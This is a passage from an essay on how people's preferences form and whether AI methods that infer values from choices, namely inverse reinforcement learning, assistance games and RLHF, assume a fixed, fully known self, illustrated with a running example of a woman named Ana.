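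Detection rates vary too much between these studies for a single figure to summarize the size of the effect. People may also miss a switch because they weren't paying attention, forgot what they chose, or liked two similar faces almost equally. Choice blindness is therefore fairly weak evidence that people lack preferences, but much better evidence that they can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. Ana could likewise be sincere when she tells her friend that she has found out what matters to her, and still be mistaken.

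But these experiments don't show that people would accept just any account of themselves. If somebody told Ana she had decided to stop seeing her father, she would be very unlikely to start explaining why.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 women to rate household articles such as toasters, and then let each woman choose one of two articles to keep. When the women rated everything again, they tended to score the article they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists took this *spreading* of the ratings as evidence that choosing changes what people like, and repeated the experiment many times over the next fifty years.

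In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that ratings would spread apart after a choice even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose Ana's liking for one mug is 7 and for another is 5, but her ratings vary a little from day to day, and today she gives both a 6. Asked to choose, she will probably take the mug she really likes more. If she next rates them 7 and 5, the gap has grown from 0 to 2, although she likes both mugs as much as before. Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate everything twice before they chose. The ratings still spread, although the choice came too late to affect them.

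Researchers have since corrected for this in two main ways. Some measure the spreading when the choice comes between the two ratings, then subtract the spreading when the choice comes after both. Others use choices that cannot reveal any preference. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too fast to see, but the screen had shown no destinations. They later gave a higher rating than before to the destination they thought they had chosen, but not to one that a computer had chosen for them. In 2021 Maya Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that made such corrections, with about 2,200 participants, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

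So choosing seems to make people like an option somewhat more. This gives modest support to the philosophers who think a choice can add to what a person values, though liking a toaster more is much less than acquiring an end. If, as Chen and Risen argue, part of the old effect arose because choices reveal a liking that the first ratings missed, then people had that liking before they chose, and to that extent their choices did reveal a preference.

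### What stays the same for years

People's broad values look steadier than the prices they put on things. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten values, including security, achievement, tradition, self-direction and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). One of his questionnaires describes people by what is important to them and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. In 2016 Taciano Milfont and colleagues reported that, among nearly 4,000 New Zealanders studied over three years, those who cared more than others about a given value at the start mostly still did at the end. When people's values do change, the changes tend to be consistent with one another. In a 2009 paper, Anat Bardi and colleagues found that people who came to care more about one value tended to care slightly less about those that conflict with it.

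This kind of stability has limits. Ana could keep her place relative to other people while everyone's concern for security rose. She might also give the same flattering account of herself in each survey, much as the business students stuck to their first price. Still, it is hard to believe that thousands of people would give similar answers for years if those answers reflected nothing real about them. But the answers are very general, and we can't tell from Ana's high scores on both benevolence and achievement whether she will go to Lisbon.

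Preferences for particular things can be steady too if people know the things well. In 2003 the economist John List randomly gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value, then offered to swap it for the other. If their preferences did not depend on which one they had been given, about half should have swapped. About 45 percent of professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors. Ordinary visitors who frequently traded swapped at about the same rate as dealers. Experience may not fully explain these results, because dealers may think more about resale than about what they like, and frequent traders may have been more willing to swap even before they gained experience.

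A little experience does less to settle preferences. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch gambles being played before choosing between them and setting prices. This made the usual reversals less common, but they still outnumbered the opposite kind. In the noise experiment, Ariely and colleagues found that the effect of the first number persisted as people heard the sound repeatedly. Those listeners had about 25 minutes with a sound they would never have to price again, whereas a collector may trade cards for years and regret some of the trades. Ana has had dinner with her father hundreds of times but has never lived abroad, so her preference about Fridays is probably more settled than her preference about Lisbon.

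### Stable ends and unstable rankings

These experiments count against the idea that people already have a complete ranking, with a price for everything, and consult it when they answer. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat each choice or rating as a measurement of a settled preference, but not for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who think people construct preferences from reasons and values.

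Even if people lack ready-made preferences, this doesn't support Sandel, because it doesn't follow that they must look deeper and discover their ends. The student who offered $56 for a keyboard constructed her answer and discovered nothing about herself, since the answer partly tracked a number the government had assigned to her. A constructed answer may express an end the person has had for years, a passing mood, or nothing at all, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it was constructed.

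The experiments don't show that people lack ends either. Suppose Ana has cared about both her father and her work for twenty years. On Monday her manager asks about Friday, and she ranks overtime above dinner with her father. On Thursday her brother asks, and she ranks dinner first. Her ranking has changed, but she may care about both as much as before. Caring about her father doesn't settle how to rank dinner with him against overtime. She has to work that out when somebody asks, so it isn't surprising that her manager and her brother get different answers.

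Whether Ana made a mistake on one of those days depends partly on what she would say if she saw both answers together. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) re-examines an experiment on this by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck. Participants said whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules of consistency, then chose between lotteries, and then saw where they had broken a rule they had endorsed. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. They endorsed the standard rules 85 percent of the time and the opposite rules only 10 percent.

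But Bayle and colleagues found that people treated their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. The first was transitivity. The second was that removing an option a person did not pick should not change that person's choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, though the effect was smaller. The other four rules may have been too complicated for people to see what they had done wrong.

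Many people, then, want to be consistent in some respects and are willing to revise their choices. Ana might feel the same about her two answers. Her wish to be consistent would give her a reason to change one of them, but she could remove the conflict by giving up either the dinners or the overtime. To decide which, she has to think about her father and her work.

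## What do methods that learn from choices assume about the person?

Ana's calendar shows what she did on Fridays but not what she thought about beforehand. Computer scientists have developed three main methods that use records like this to estimate what someone wants. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour, assistance games add a machine that acts alongside the person, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's comparisons of two answers. All three represent what people want with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation or action a number.

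### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions that fit when the behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would have earned more.

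To check whether a reward function fits, we need the total reward a person can expect from a given situation onwards if she sticks to her routine. Call this V. It usually counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. In the derivation that Oh gives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the reward function fits if, in every situation s and for every alternative action a,

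Σ P(s′ | s, usual action) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P is the probability that an action leads to the new situation s′, and each sum is over all possible next situations. So the person's usual action must lead, on average, to a future at least as good as any alternative would.

Suppose Ana works overtime every Friday instead of going to dinner. A reward function fits her behaviour if what follows overtime is worth at least as much to her as what follows dinner. Values of 10 for overtime and 6 for dinner fit, and so do 6 and 5.9. Zero for everything also fits, because if Ana cared about nothing, no routine would be worse than any other. Ng and Russell chose among the functions that fit by looking for one that made the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin, which breaks the tie but adds no evidence about Ana.

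Few people behave optimally. If Ana sometimes has dinner with her father on a Friday that is otherwise like the rest, her behaviour is optimal only if the two evenings are worth exactly the same to her. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people choose better options more often, but not always. They studied drivers, and gave each route a probability:

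P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

The list f describes the route, for example by its miles of motorway and number of left turns. The list θ gives each feature a weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The computer adjusts the weights until the routes it predicts have the same features, on average, as the routes people took. Many sets of probabilities would achieve this, and the method uses the one that spreads probability as evenly across the routes as matching those averages allows. Researchers call this model of choice a *Boltzmann model*.

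Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips kept out of the training data, the predicted route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The researchers fitted a single set of weights to all the drivers, which assumes that all 25 wanted the same things.

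The method can predict drivers well without finding out what they want. If the reward depends only on a route's features, and the method's routes have the same features as the driver's, they earn the same reward whatever weights the driver really had. That is enough for a navigation app, but it is less reassuring for an assistant that has to decide something Ana has never decided before, such as whether to look for flats in Lisbon. The approach has nonetheless lasted, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a refined version as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

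### Sharing a reward with a machine

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with a robot that only watches. If it copies the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning, it will pursue coffee for itself. And someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never explains the steps or shows where the spare beans are. They therefore described the problem as a game, which researchers now call an *assistance game*:

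1. Chance selects a starting situation and a value of θ, which determines what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value is.
2. The human observes θ, but the robot does not.
3. At each step, both players observe the situation and act.
4. Both receive the same reward, R(situation, human's action, robot's action; θ).
5. The robot updates its beliefs about θ in light of what the human did, and play continues.

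The solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ], where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this and started with no idea of θ learns only that θ is above one half. Its best guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot can take this as a sign that she has only a slight preference. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

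When a machine is learning from someone, her best choice may be the option she likes slightly less. If Ana knows her assistant is learning from her calendar, she might go to a dull dinner in January so the assistant keeps her Fridays free in June. An economist who inferred her preferences from that choice would get them wrong.

The human in this game knows what she wants, and the robot is uncertain about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game with an economist's model of an employer and an employee, who have different aims. In AI, they argue, the whole difficulty is that the machine lacks information the human has. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, where earlier studies used around ten or fewer, but the human still knows from the start which one is right. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), too, the human knows the objective and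 the robot does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets what the human wants vary from one round to the next, but still treats it as information that she has and the assistant lacks.

### Choosing between two answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback became famous through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Engineers first train a language model on about 10,000 examples of good answers. They then show people two or more answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 questions. Finally, the language model answers about 31,000 more questions, the reward model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring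 answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). It turns two scores into a prediction with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

The predicted chance that people prefer the first answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. It is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 73 percent if the first answer scores one point more. Training minimises a penalty, −log P(people prefer the chosen answer), averaged over all the comparisons. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen answer a 73 percent chance, and 1.31 if the model gave it a 27 percent chance.

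In the last step, training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original language model:

E[r(y)] − λ × (distance from the original model)

The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Engineers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, and a language model optimized too strongly for the score will produce answers that score well but that nobody likes. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that reward models agreed with human judgements only about 60 to 75 percent of the time.

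### How companies train models in 2026

These comparisons are now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes how models, after initial training on large amounts of text, learn from examples of following instructions, from preferences, and from *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code works. In several recent methods, engineers train separate specialist models for different skills and then train one final model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The companies behind the leading closed models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not publish their full methods, so much of the detail comes from open models.

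Preference comparisons still matter most for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone, format and warmth towards someone panicking about a presentation. Other AI models now make many of these comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle. Engineers also use rubrics, in which a model lists what a good answer to a particular question would contain and a model then grades answers against the list. Companies still use human comparisons and often regard them as a competitive advantage, but Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but have biases that are easy to miss.

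So an objection to inferring values from choices applies to only part of how these models learn. It applies most directly to learning from human comparisons, and to any assistant that learns about a user like Ana from what she does. It doesn't apply when a program checks a proof, because that involves no inference about anyone's values. It applies less directly when a model applies a written principle, because somebody has already stated the value in words, although training may still reduce the judgement to a score.

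### Eight Fridays out of ten

Suppose Ana's calendar shows overtime on eight Fridays out of ten and dinner with her father on the other two. When there are only two options, the Boltzmann model has the same form as the formula for comparing two answers, here with one extra number:

P(overtime) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The gap is the utility of overtime minus the utility of dinner. The extra number, β, measures Ana's *rationality*. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β rises above 0, she picks the better option more reliably. If β is negative, she picks the worse option more than half the time.

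Her odds of working overtime are 8 to 2, or 4 to 1. In the model these odds equal exp(β × gap), so β × gap must be ln 4, or about 1.39. If we assume that β is 1, the gap is 1.39. But her choices determine only the product, and other pairs of numbers give the same one:

| Rationality (β) | Utility gap | What this implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers overtime, and the two dinners were lapses |
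| 2 | 0.69 | She prefers overtime by half as much, but chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers dinner, and the eight shifts were lapses |

All three rows predict that she works overtime 80 percent of the time. With data from a thousand Fridays, we could estimate more exactly how often she works, but we still couldn't tell which row is right.

The difference between the first two rows is mostly harmless, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and an assistant would choose overtime for Ana in either case. Under the third row, it would choose dinner. It is hard to believe that anyone is anti-rational in general, since a person who always picked what she liked least would not survive long. But people can act against what they want quite reliably in one part of life. The addict who wishes he did not prefer smoking may still smoke every day, and Ana may find it very hard to refuse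 her manager. The third row is therefore a crude version of a serious possibility, but only for her Friday evenings.

The model also treats any exception to Ana's preference as random. If she prefers overtime, the two dinners count as lapses, even if one was on her father's birthday and the other was in the week he had flu. A designer could add birthdays and illnesses as features, just as Ziebart and colleagues included left turns, but would already need some idea of what Ana cares about to know that these are the right features.

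### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Other models have this problem too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into her reward function and her *planner*, which is everything that turns the reward into action, including her biases and bad habits. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless.

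Their result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. The result also means that an assistant with no assumptions about the planner has no safe option. Whatever the assistant does, it would fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour.

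Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and a common response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. By this standard, three absurd explanations do very well:

- Ana wants nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- In every situation, Ana wants to do exactly what she does, and she does it.
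- In every situation, Ana wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always does what she wants least.

Each is a description of her behaviour plus a line or two of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the description, because it has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A more believable explanation might be that Ana loves her father but finds it hard to say no at the end of a tiring week. It would also have to include how tired she has to be, how much her manager's tone matters and why Thursdays are different, so it is probably longer.

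A preference for simplicity also fails to rule out the opposite of the right answer. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner in the true explanation, the signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The program gets only a few characters longer. The third row of the table shows this case.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible and reversing the signs adds little complexity. They argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex. Part of their evidence is the effect of social security numbers on prices, since a full explanation would have to include how strongly a number affects what each person would pay for wine and for chocolate. They also point out that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which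 choices are rational. The claim that the true explanation is more complex is plausible, but the argument about reversed signs would succeed without it.

They compare their result to Hume's view that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because on most accounts what Ana wants is itself a fact about her. Their problem is closer to that of a detective whose only piece of evidence fits two suspects. The proof concerns only what people do. Evidence about how Ana's brain reaches a decision might rule out some planners, though researchers would need further assumptions to interpret it.

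### Adding assumptions about mistakes

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which reward functions are likely. For example, Ana's friend never considers that Ana might hate everything she chooses.

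Suppose we make one modest assumption, that Ana prefers more pay to less for otherwise identical shifts. If she takes the better-paid shift nine times out of ten when two such shifts differ by 20 euros, then β must be positive, because she usually picks the option we have assumed she prefers. This rules out the third row. We can also measure the gap in euros if her utility rises steadily with money over this range. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to ln 9, or about 2.20, so a gap of 1.39 means that overtime is worth about 1.39 / 2.20 × 20, or roughly 13 euros, more to her than dinner with her father.

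That figure depends on a second assumption, that Ana thinks as carefully and clearly about her father as she does about her pay. Her friend might doubt this, because someone can be good at comparing wages and still put off thinking about an aging parent.

Researchers have therefore built models that include particular kinds of error. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards. Another team started with a roughly rational planner and let it adapt to someone who made systematic mistakes. These models are more realistic, but a designer still has to decide which patterns are mistakes. If Ana always chooses money now over dinner later, the designer could model her as impatient or as someone who likes money. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a model with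 the wrong assumptions can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

*Resource-rational* models treat many apparent mistakes as sensible ways of saving time and effort. Suppose Ana's manager sends the request at four o'clock. She can accept with one tap, but to refuse she has to think of an excuse and write it, which lowers her utility by 2 units. She will accept even if dinner would be 1.5 units better. The eight shifts then show only that dinner was not more than 2 units better on those evenings. This conclusion is more cautious than the Boltzmann model's, and probably fairer.

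Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach will solve the problem. They say that it seems extremely difficult to apply and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. The second objection applies to theories that explain biases by what worked for our ancestors, but not to the calculation about Ana, which doesn't involve evolution. But that calculation does need a figure for how much refusing would harm her. If refusing would do her no harm, the same eight shifts would show that she preferred overtime, so the designer has again had to assume something about Ana that isn't in the calendar.

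### Four assumptions about the person

The three methods use different data, but in their standard forms they describe people in much the same way. They assume that what someone wants is:

- *Fixed.* In the 2016 assistance game, θ never changes. The taxi drivers had the same weights for twelve weeks, and a reward model treats comparisons from different weeks as evidence about the same scores.
- *Known to its owner.* The assistance game states this openly. The other two methods do not require people to be able to describe their reward function, but their choices have to follow it apart from some random noise.
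- *Complete.* A reward function gives every option a number, so any two options are either equal or one is better.
- *Expressible as one number.* However many things a person cares about, the method adds them up into a single score.

The third assumption excludes options that Chang calls "on a par". If Ana leans towards Lisbon half the time, a Boltzmann model treats going and staying as equally good, though they may only be on a par. Some companies also collect data in a way that hides this problem. Lambert describes an eight-point scale on which raters cannot say that two answers are equally good.

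The fourth assumption causes trouble when a company combines the judgements of several people. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but no set of scores for the three answers can reproduce these majorities. The best the reward model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50 percent for every pair, just as it would if the raters had no preferences.

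Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace these assumptions to the fields engineers borrowed their tools from. Much of the mathematics comes from control engineering, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy to move a machine. Economists added the idea that a single function can represent someone's preferences. A few economists objected that people also have preferences about their own preferences. The standard training process does not account for these higher-level preferences.

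### What alignment researchers mean by values

In their August 2026 review, Smart and colleagues asked whether researchers hold these assumptions about human values. They drew up thirteen questions from philosophy, anthropology and sociology. Two of the reviewers answered them for each of the 94 papers, which date from 2016 to 2024. The reviewers then discussed many, but not all, of their disagreements. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which their answers matched.

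| Finding | Share of papers | Reviewers' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Do not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Do not say whose values they mean | 91% | 80% |
| Treat values as static | 53% | 51% |

The findings about preferences and measurement are fairly reliable, but the finding that about half the papers treat values as static is not. The reviewers agreed on that question barely more often than chance would predict, and they counted a paper as treating values as static if it did not discuss change. Smart and colleagues report an average agreement of around 85 percent, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70 percent.

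The figure for utility maximisation partly reflects the sample, because the review began with papers on learning from human feedback, which maximises a reward by design. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, reached a similar conclusion about definitions. It found that some papers didn't define value alignment, and that the definitions in the rest were varied and often shallow.

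Smart and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who trains models on preferences is committed to the view that values are individual, static and reducible to a single quantity. This seems too strong, because engineers can use a reward function as a tool without believing that people have one. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, could predict taxi routes without claiming that drivers add up weighted left turns. The InstructGPT researchers, whom the review quotes, said that their method matched the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not "any broader notion of 'human values'".

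But an engineer can stay neutral in this way only while the system is making predictions. Every row of the table about Ana predicts that she will work 80 percent of Fridays, so an assistant that only forecasts how often she will work can use any row. If the assistant also answers her manager on her behalf, it has to treat either the eight shifts or the two dinners as the mistake.

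## Does the objection to the prior self apply to these methods?

Sandel objected to the idea of a self that has nothing to discover by reflecting. The standard methods for learning from choices describe people similarly, although engineers can change more of that description than a communitarian might expect.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

On Sandel's account, a person whose ends are all possessions can ask only how strongly she wants things and how to get them. The method that predicted the Pittsburgh taxi routes is restricted in much the same way, because it can only find weights for the features a designer has listed. If the designer leaves out "her father eats alone", observing Ana on more Fridays will not add it. The method will assign its effect to whichever listed features go with it, and the resulting weights may indicate that Ana dislikes working in winter.

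Sandel also complained that the prior self already knows everything within its bounds. The human in an assistance game knows from the start what she wants, so she has nothing to learn about herself as she teaches the robot.

This comparison is an interpretation, not a research finding. Sandel was writing about a theory of justice, and the papers that introduced these methods do not discuss him. The comparison also fails in one important respect, because the prior self is a claim about what people are, whereas engineers can use a reward function just to make predictions. An engineer can fit three weights to Ana's calendar and still believe that being her father's daughter is part of who she is.

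Many current systems don't use a fixed list of features either. Companies train neural networks, called reward models, on people's comparisons of answers, and the networks learn from these comparisons which aspects of an answer affect people's choices. Such a network might learn that people dislike a condescending tone even if no engineer had thought of it.

A reward learner can therefore learn facts about Ana's psychology, such as how much she will give up for her father. But it cannot record that an end is part of who she is, or that the end is worth having. A reward function can represent a constitutive end only as a very large weight, and it would represent a compulsion the same way.

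### The nurse and the money

Suppose Ana has worked on Saturdays since the fall. She may value the money, or she may be working to pay for her father's nurse and would rather have the day off. Both explanations fit her record, but they predict different choices if the city starts paying for the nurse.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula that separates the two. The value of an outcome o is

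V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is the difference that o makes to what she can expect from x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)]

Suppose Ana values her father having a nurse at 10, and his not having one at 0. If she works, there is a 90 percent chance that he has one. If she doesn't, the chance is 20 percent, because her brother sometimes pays. The impact of a shift is then 9 − 2 = 7. If she values a free Saturday at 3, the shift is worth 7 − 3 = 4 in total.

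| | She values the money | She is paying for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a shift for its own sake, including the pay | 4 | −3 |
| Impact on her father's care | 0 | 7 |
| Total now | 4 | 4 |
| Total once the nurse is free | 4 | −3 |

Because the totals are equal now, a Boltzmann model makes the same prediction on either account. Once the nurse is free, Ana's shifts no longer affect her father's care, so she keeps working only if she values the money.

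De Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function leaves out this structure. It can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated against flu and not having flu, but not that she values the vaccination because it prevents flu. He thinks this is partly why researchers have overlooked a way to predict values that people haven't revealed. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health. Spotify can predict musical tastes from what millions of people play, but this approach won't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. Given information about what people value most, a system could still infer that they would want to avoid it.

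His complaint applies to a utility function that only ranks outcomes, but it is too strong as a criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which already separates what a person finds rewarding from what her actions lead to. If the designer includes the nurse as a feature and specifies that shifts pay for the nurse, the method can represent both accounts. If Ana's brother paid in March and she took no shifts that month, that would be evidence that she values the nurse rather than the shifts themselves. De Font-Reaulx himself says that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. The distinction is lost when a designer attaches the reward directly to the shifts, or when a rater reports only which of two answers is better.

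A more serious limit of the formula is that its connections are causal. Suppose Ana pays for the nurse because she wants to be a good daughter. Paying is part of what she thinks being a good daughter involves. It doesn't cause her to be one in the way that a vaccination prevents flu. She may come to think that a good daughter would sit with her father herself. The formula could then give paying for the nurse a lower value, but it could not represent her reason.

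### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

"Good daughter" is a thick concept, like Taylor's "brave" and "cowardly". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences by applying such concepts, and that a system needs to model the concepts to predict people's preferences about new options in ways they would endorse. A designer might try to model each concept as a weighted feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this but raise two objections.

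The first is that using weights assumes people can always trade one value against another. In their example, a person can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, and also deny that they are equally good.

The second is that a system cannot directly observe many of these concepts. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action furthered it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with what researchers in the field already know.

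They propose modelling decisions in three stages:

1. *Evaluate.* The person judges the options separately under each concept that matters to her. For Ana, staying is better as a matter of loyalty and Lisbon is better for her career.
2. *Commensurate.* She works out how these judgements bear on each other in the situation she is in. She might decide that her father comes first while he is frail. She may also leave some options unranked.
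3. *Decide.* She acts on the ranking she has reached, even if it is incomplete.

The second stage can do things that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose Ana's rule is that her father never spends a Friday alone and that, subject to this, she earns as much as she can. If a model gives keeping him company a weight of 8 and every 20 euros a weight of 1, it implies she would leave him alone for anything over 160 euros. If her employer has never offered more than 100 euros for a Friday, her past choices fit both the rule and the weights. But an assistant that uses the weights will accept an offer of 200 euros and leave her father alone.

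Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that people often act from habit instead of going through all three stages. A system could in principle infer someone's concepts by working backwards from her decisions, but they accept that decisions alone may reveal too little. They suggest getting approximate meanings from language models, which have learned from a great deal of text how people use words like "honest". They present all this as a research agenda and do not test it.

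Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a person's values can lie in how she divides up the possibilities, as well as in the values she assigns to actions and outcomes. Suppose Ana sees her Friday as a choice between extra pay and a quiet evening. However carefully she weighs the two, she has left out that her choice also determines whether her father has company or eats alone. Noticing this might change her mind.

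In the three-stage model, Ana can reject a strong desire because it reflects badly on her, which is the reasoning Sandel thought Rawls had left out. But the model doesn't explain how a person acquires her concepts. It could describe Rosa when she thought obedience made her a good wife and later when she thought the arrangement was unfair, but not how she got from one view to the other.

### A person who is still finding out

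The assumption that people already know what they want is easier to remove. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a person who learns what she likes by trying things. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem modelled on a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The player has to balance trying new machines against returning to the one that has done best so far. In the assisted version, each round goes as follows:

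1. The human asks for one of the machines.
2. The robot sees the request and plays that machine or another one.
3. The human sees what the machine pays, but the robot does not.

*Regret* is the total amount the pair loses by not playing the best machine every time. If the human already knows which machine is best and usually asks for it, the robot can play whichever one she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. When nobody knows the payouts at the start, no strategy can guarantee such a limit, and for some payouts the regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

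They also prove that the simple robot can fail permanently when the human is still learning. Suppose an evening of overtime is always worth 6 to Ana, while dinners vary but average 8. At the first dinner her father falls asleep, and the evening is worth 3. If Ana always picks what has gone best so far, she will ask for overtime from then on. A robot that assumes she knows what she likes will keep booking it, and neither of them will find out that dinners are better on average.

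A robot designed on the assumption that she is learning can do better. It tries every machine now and then, less often as the rounds go on, and otherwise plays the one she has requested most. As long as she requests the machine with the best average to date more often than any other, the average loss per round falls towards zero.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who played four machines for 50 rounds. Each machine paid 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot changed the total payout compared with leaving the person alone.

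| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model of her learning | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has done best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

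Assuming that the person already knew what she wanted did harm in four of the five cases. The person who learned almost optimally had little to gain from help, and lost slightly even with the right model because the researchers' training method was approximate.

The person who switched machines after every failure learned badly alone but was the easiest to help, because the robot could tell from each request whether the last machine had paid. With the robot's help her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. So an assistant may find it easier to help someone who visibly reacts to each evening than someone who learns from all of them without showing it.

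This is a good reply to the charge of transparency, although it comes from simulations. The human begins without knowing what she wants, and the mathematics still works. But she discovers only which machine pays best. The payouts don't change during a game, and she sees each one clearly. In the model, Ana could be wrong about which evenings she enjoys most, but she can't ask whether enjoyment should decide how she spends them.

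Later work on this game shows how designers can build in an answer to that kind of question. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the game to people who avoid risk, and had the robot remove the effect of this aversion so that the team made "more rational choices". Removing the aversion's effect may be right for slot machines, but if Ana won't accept even a small risk of being abroad when her father dies, her caution may express what she values.

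### Feelings as evidence

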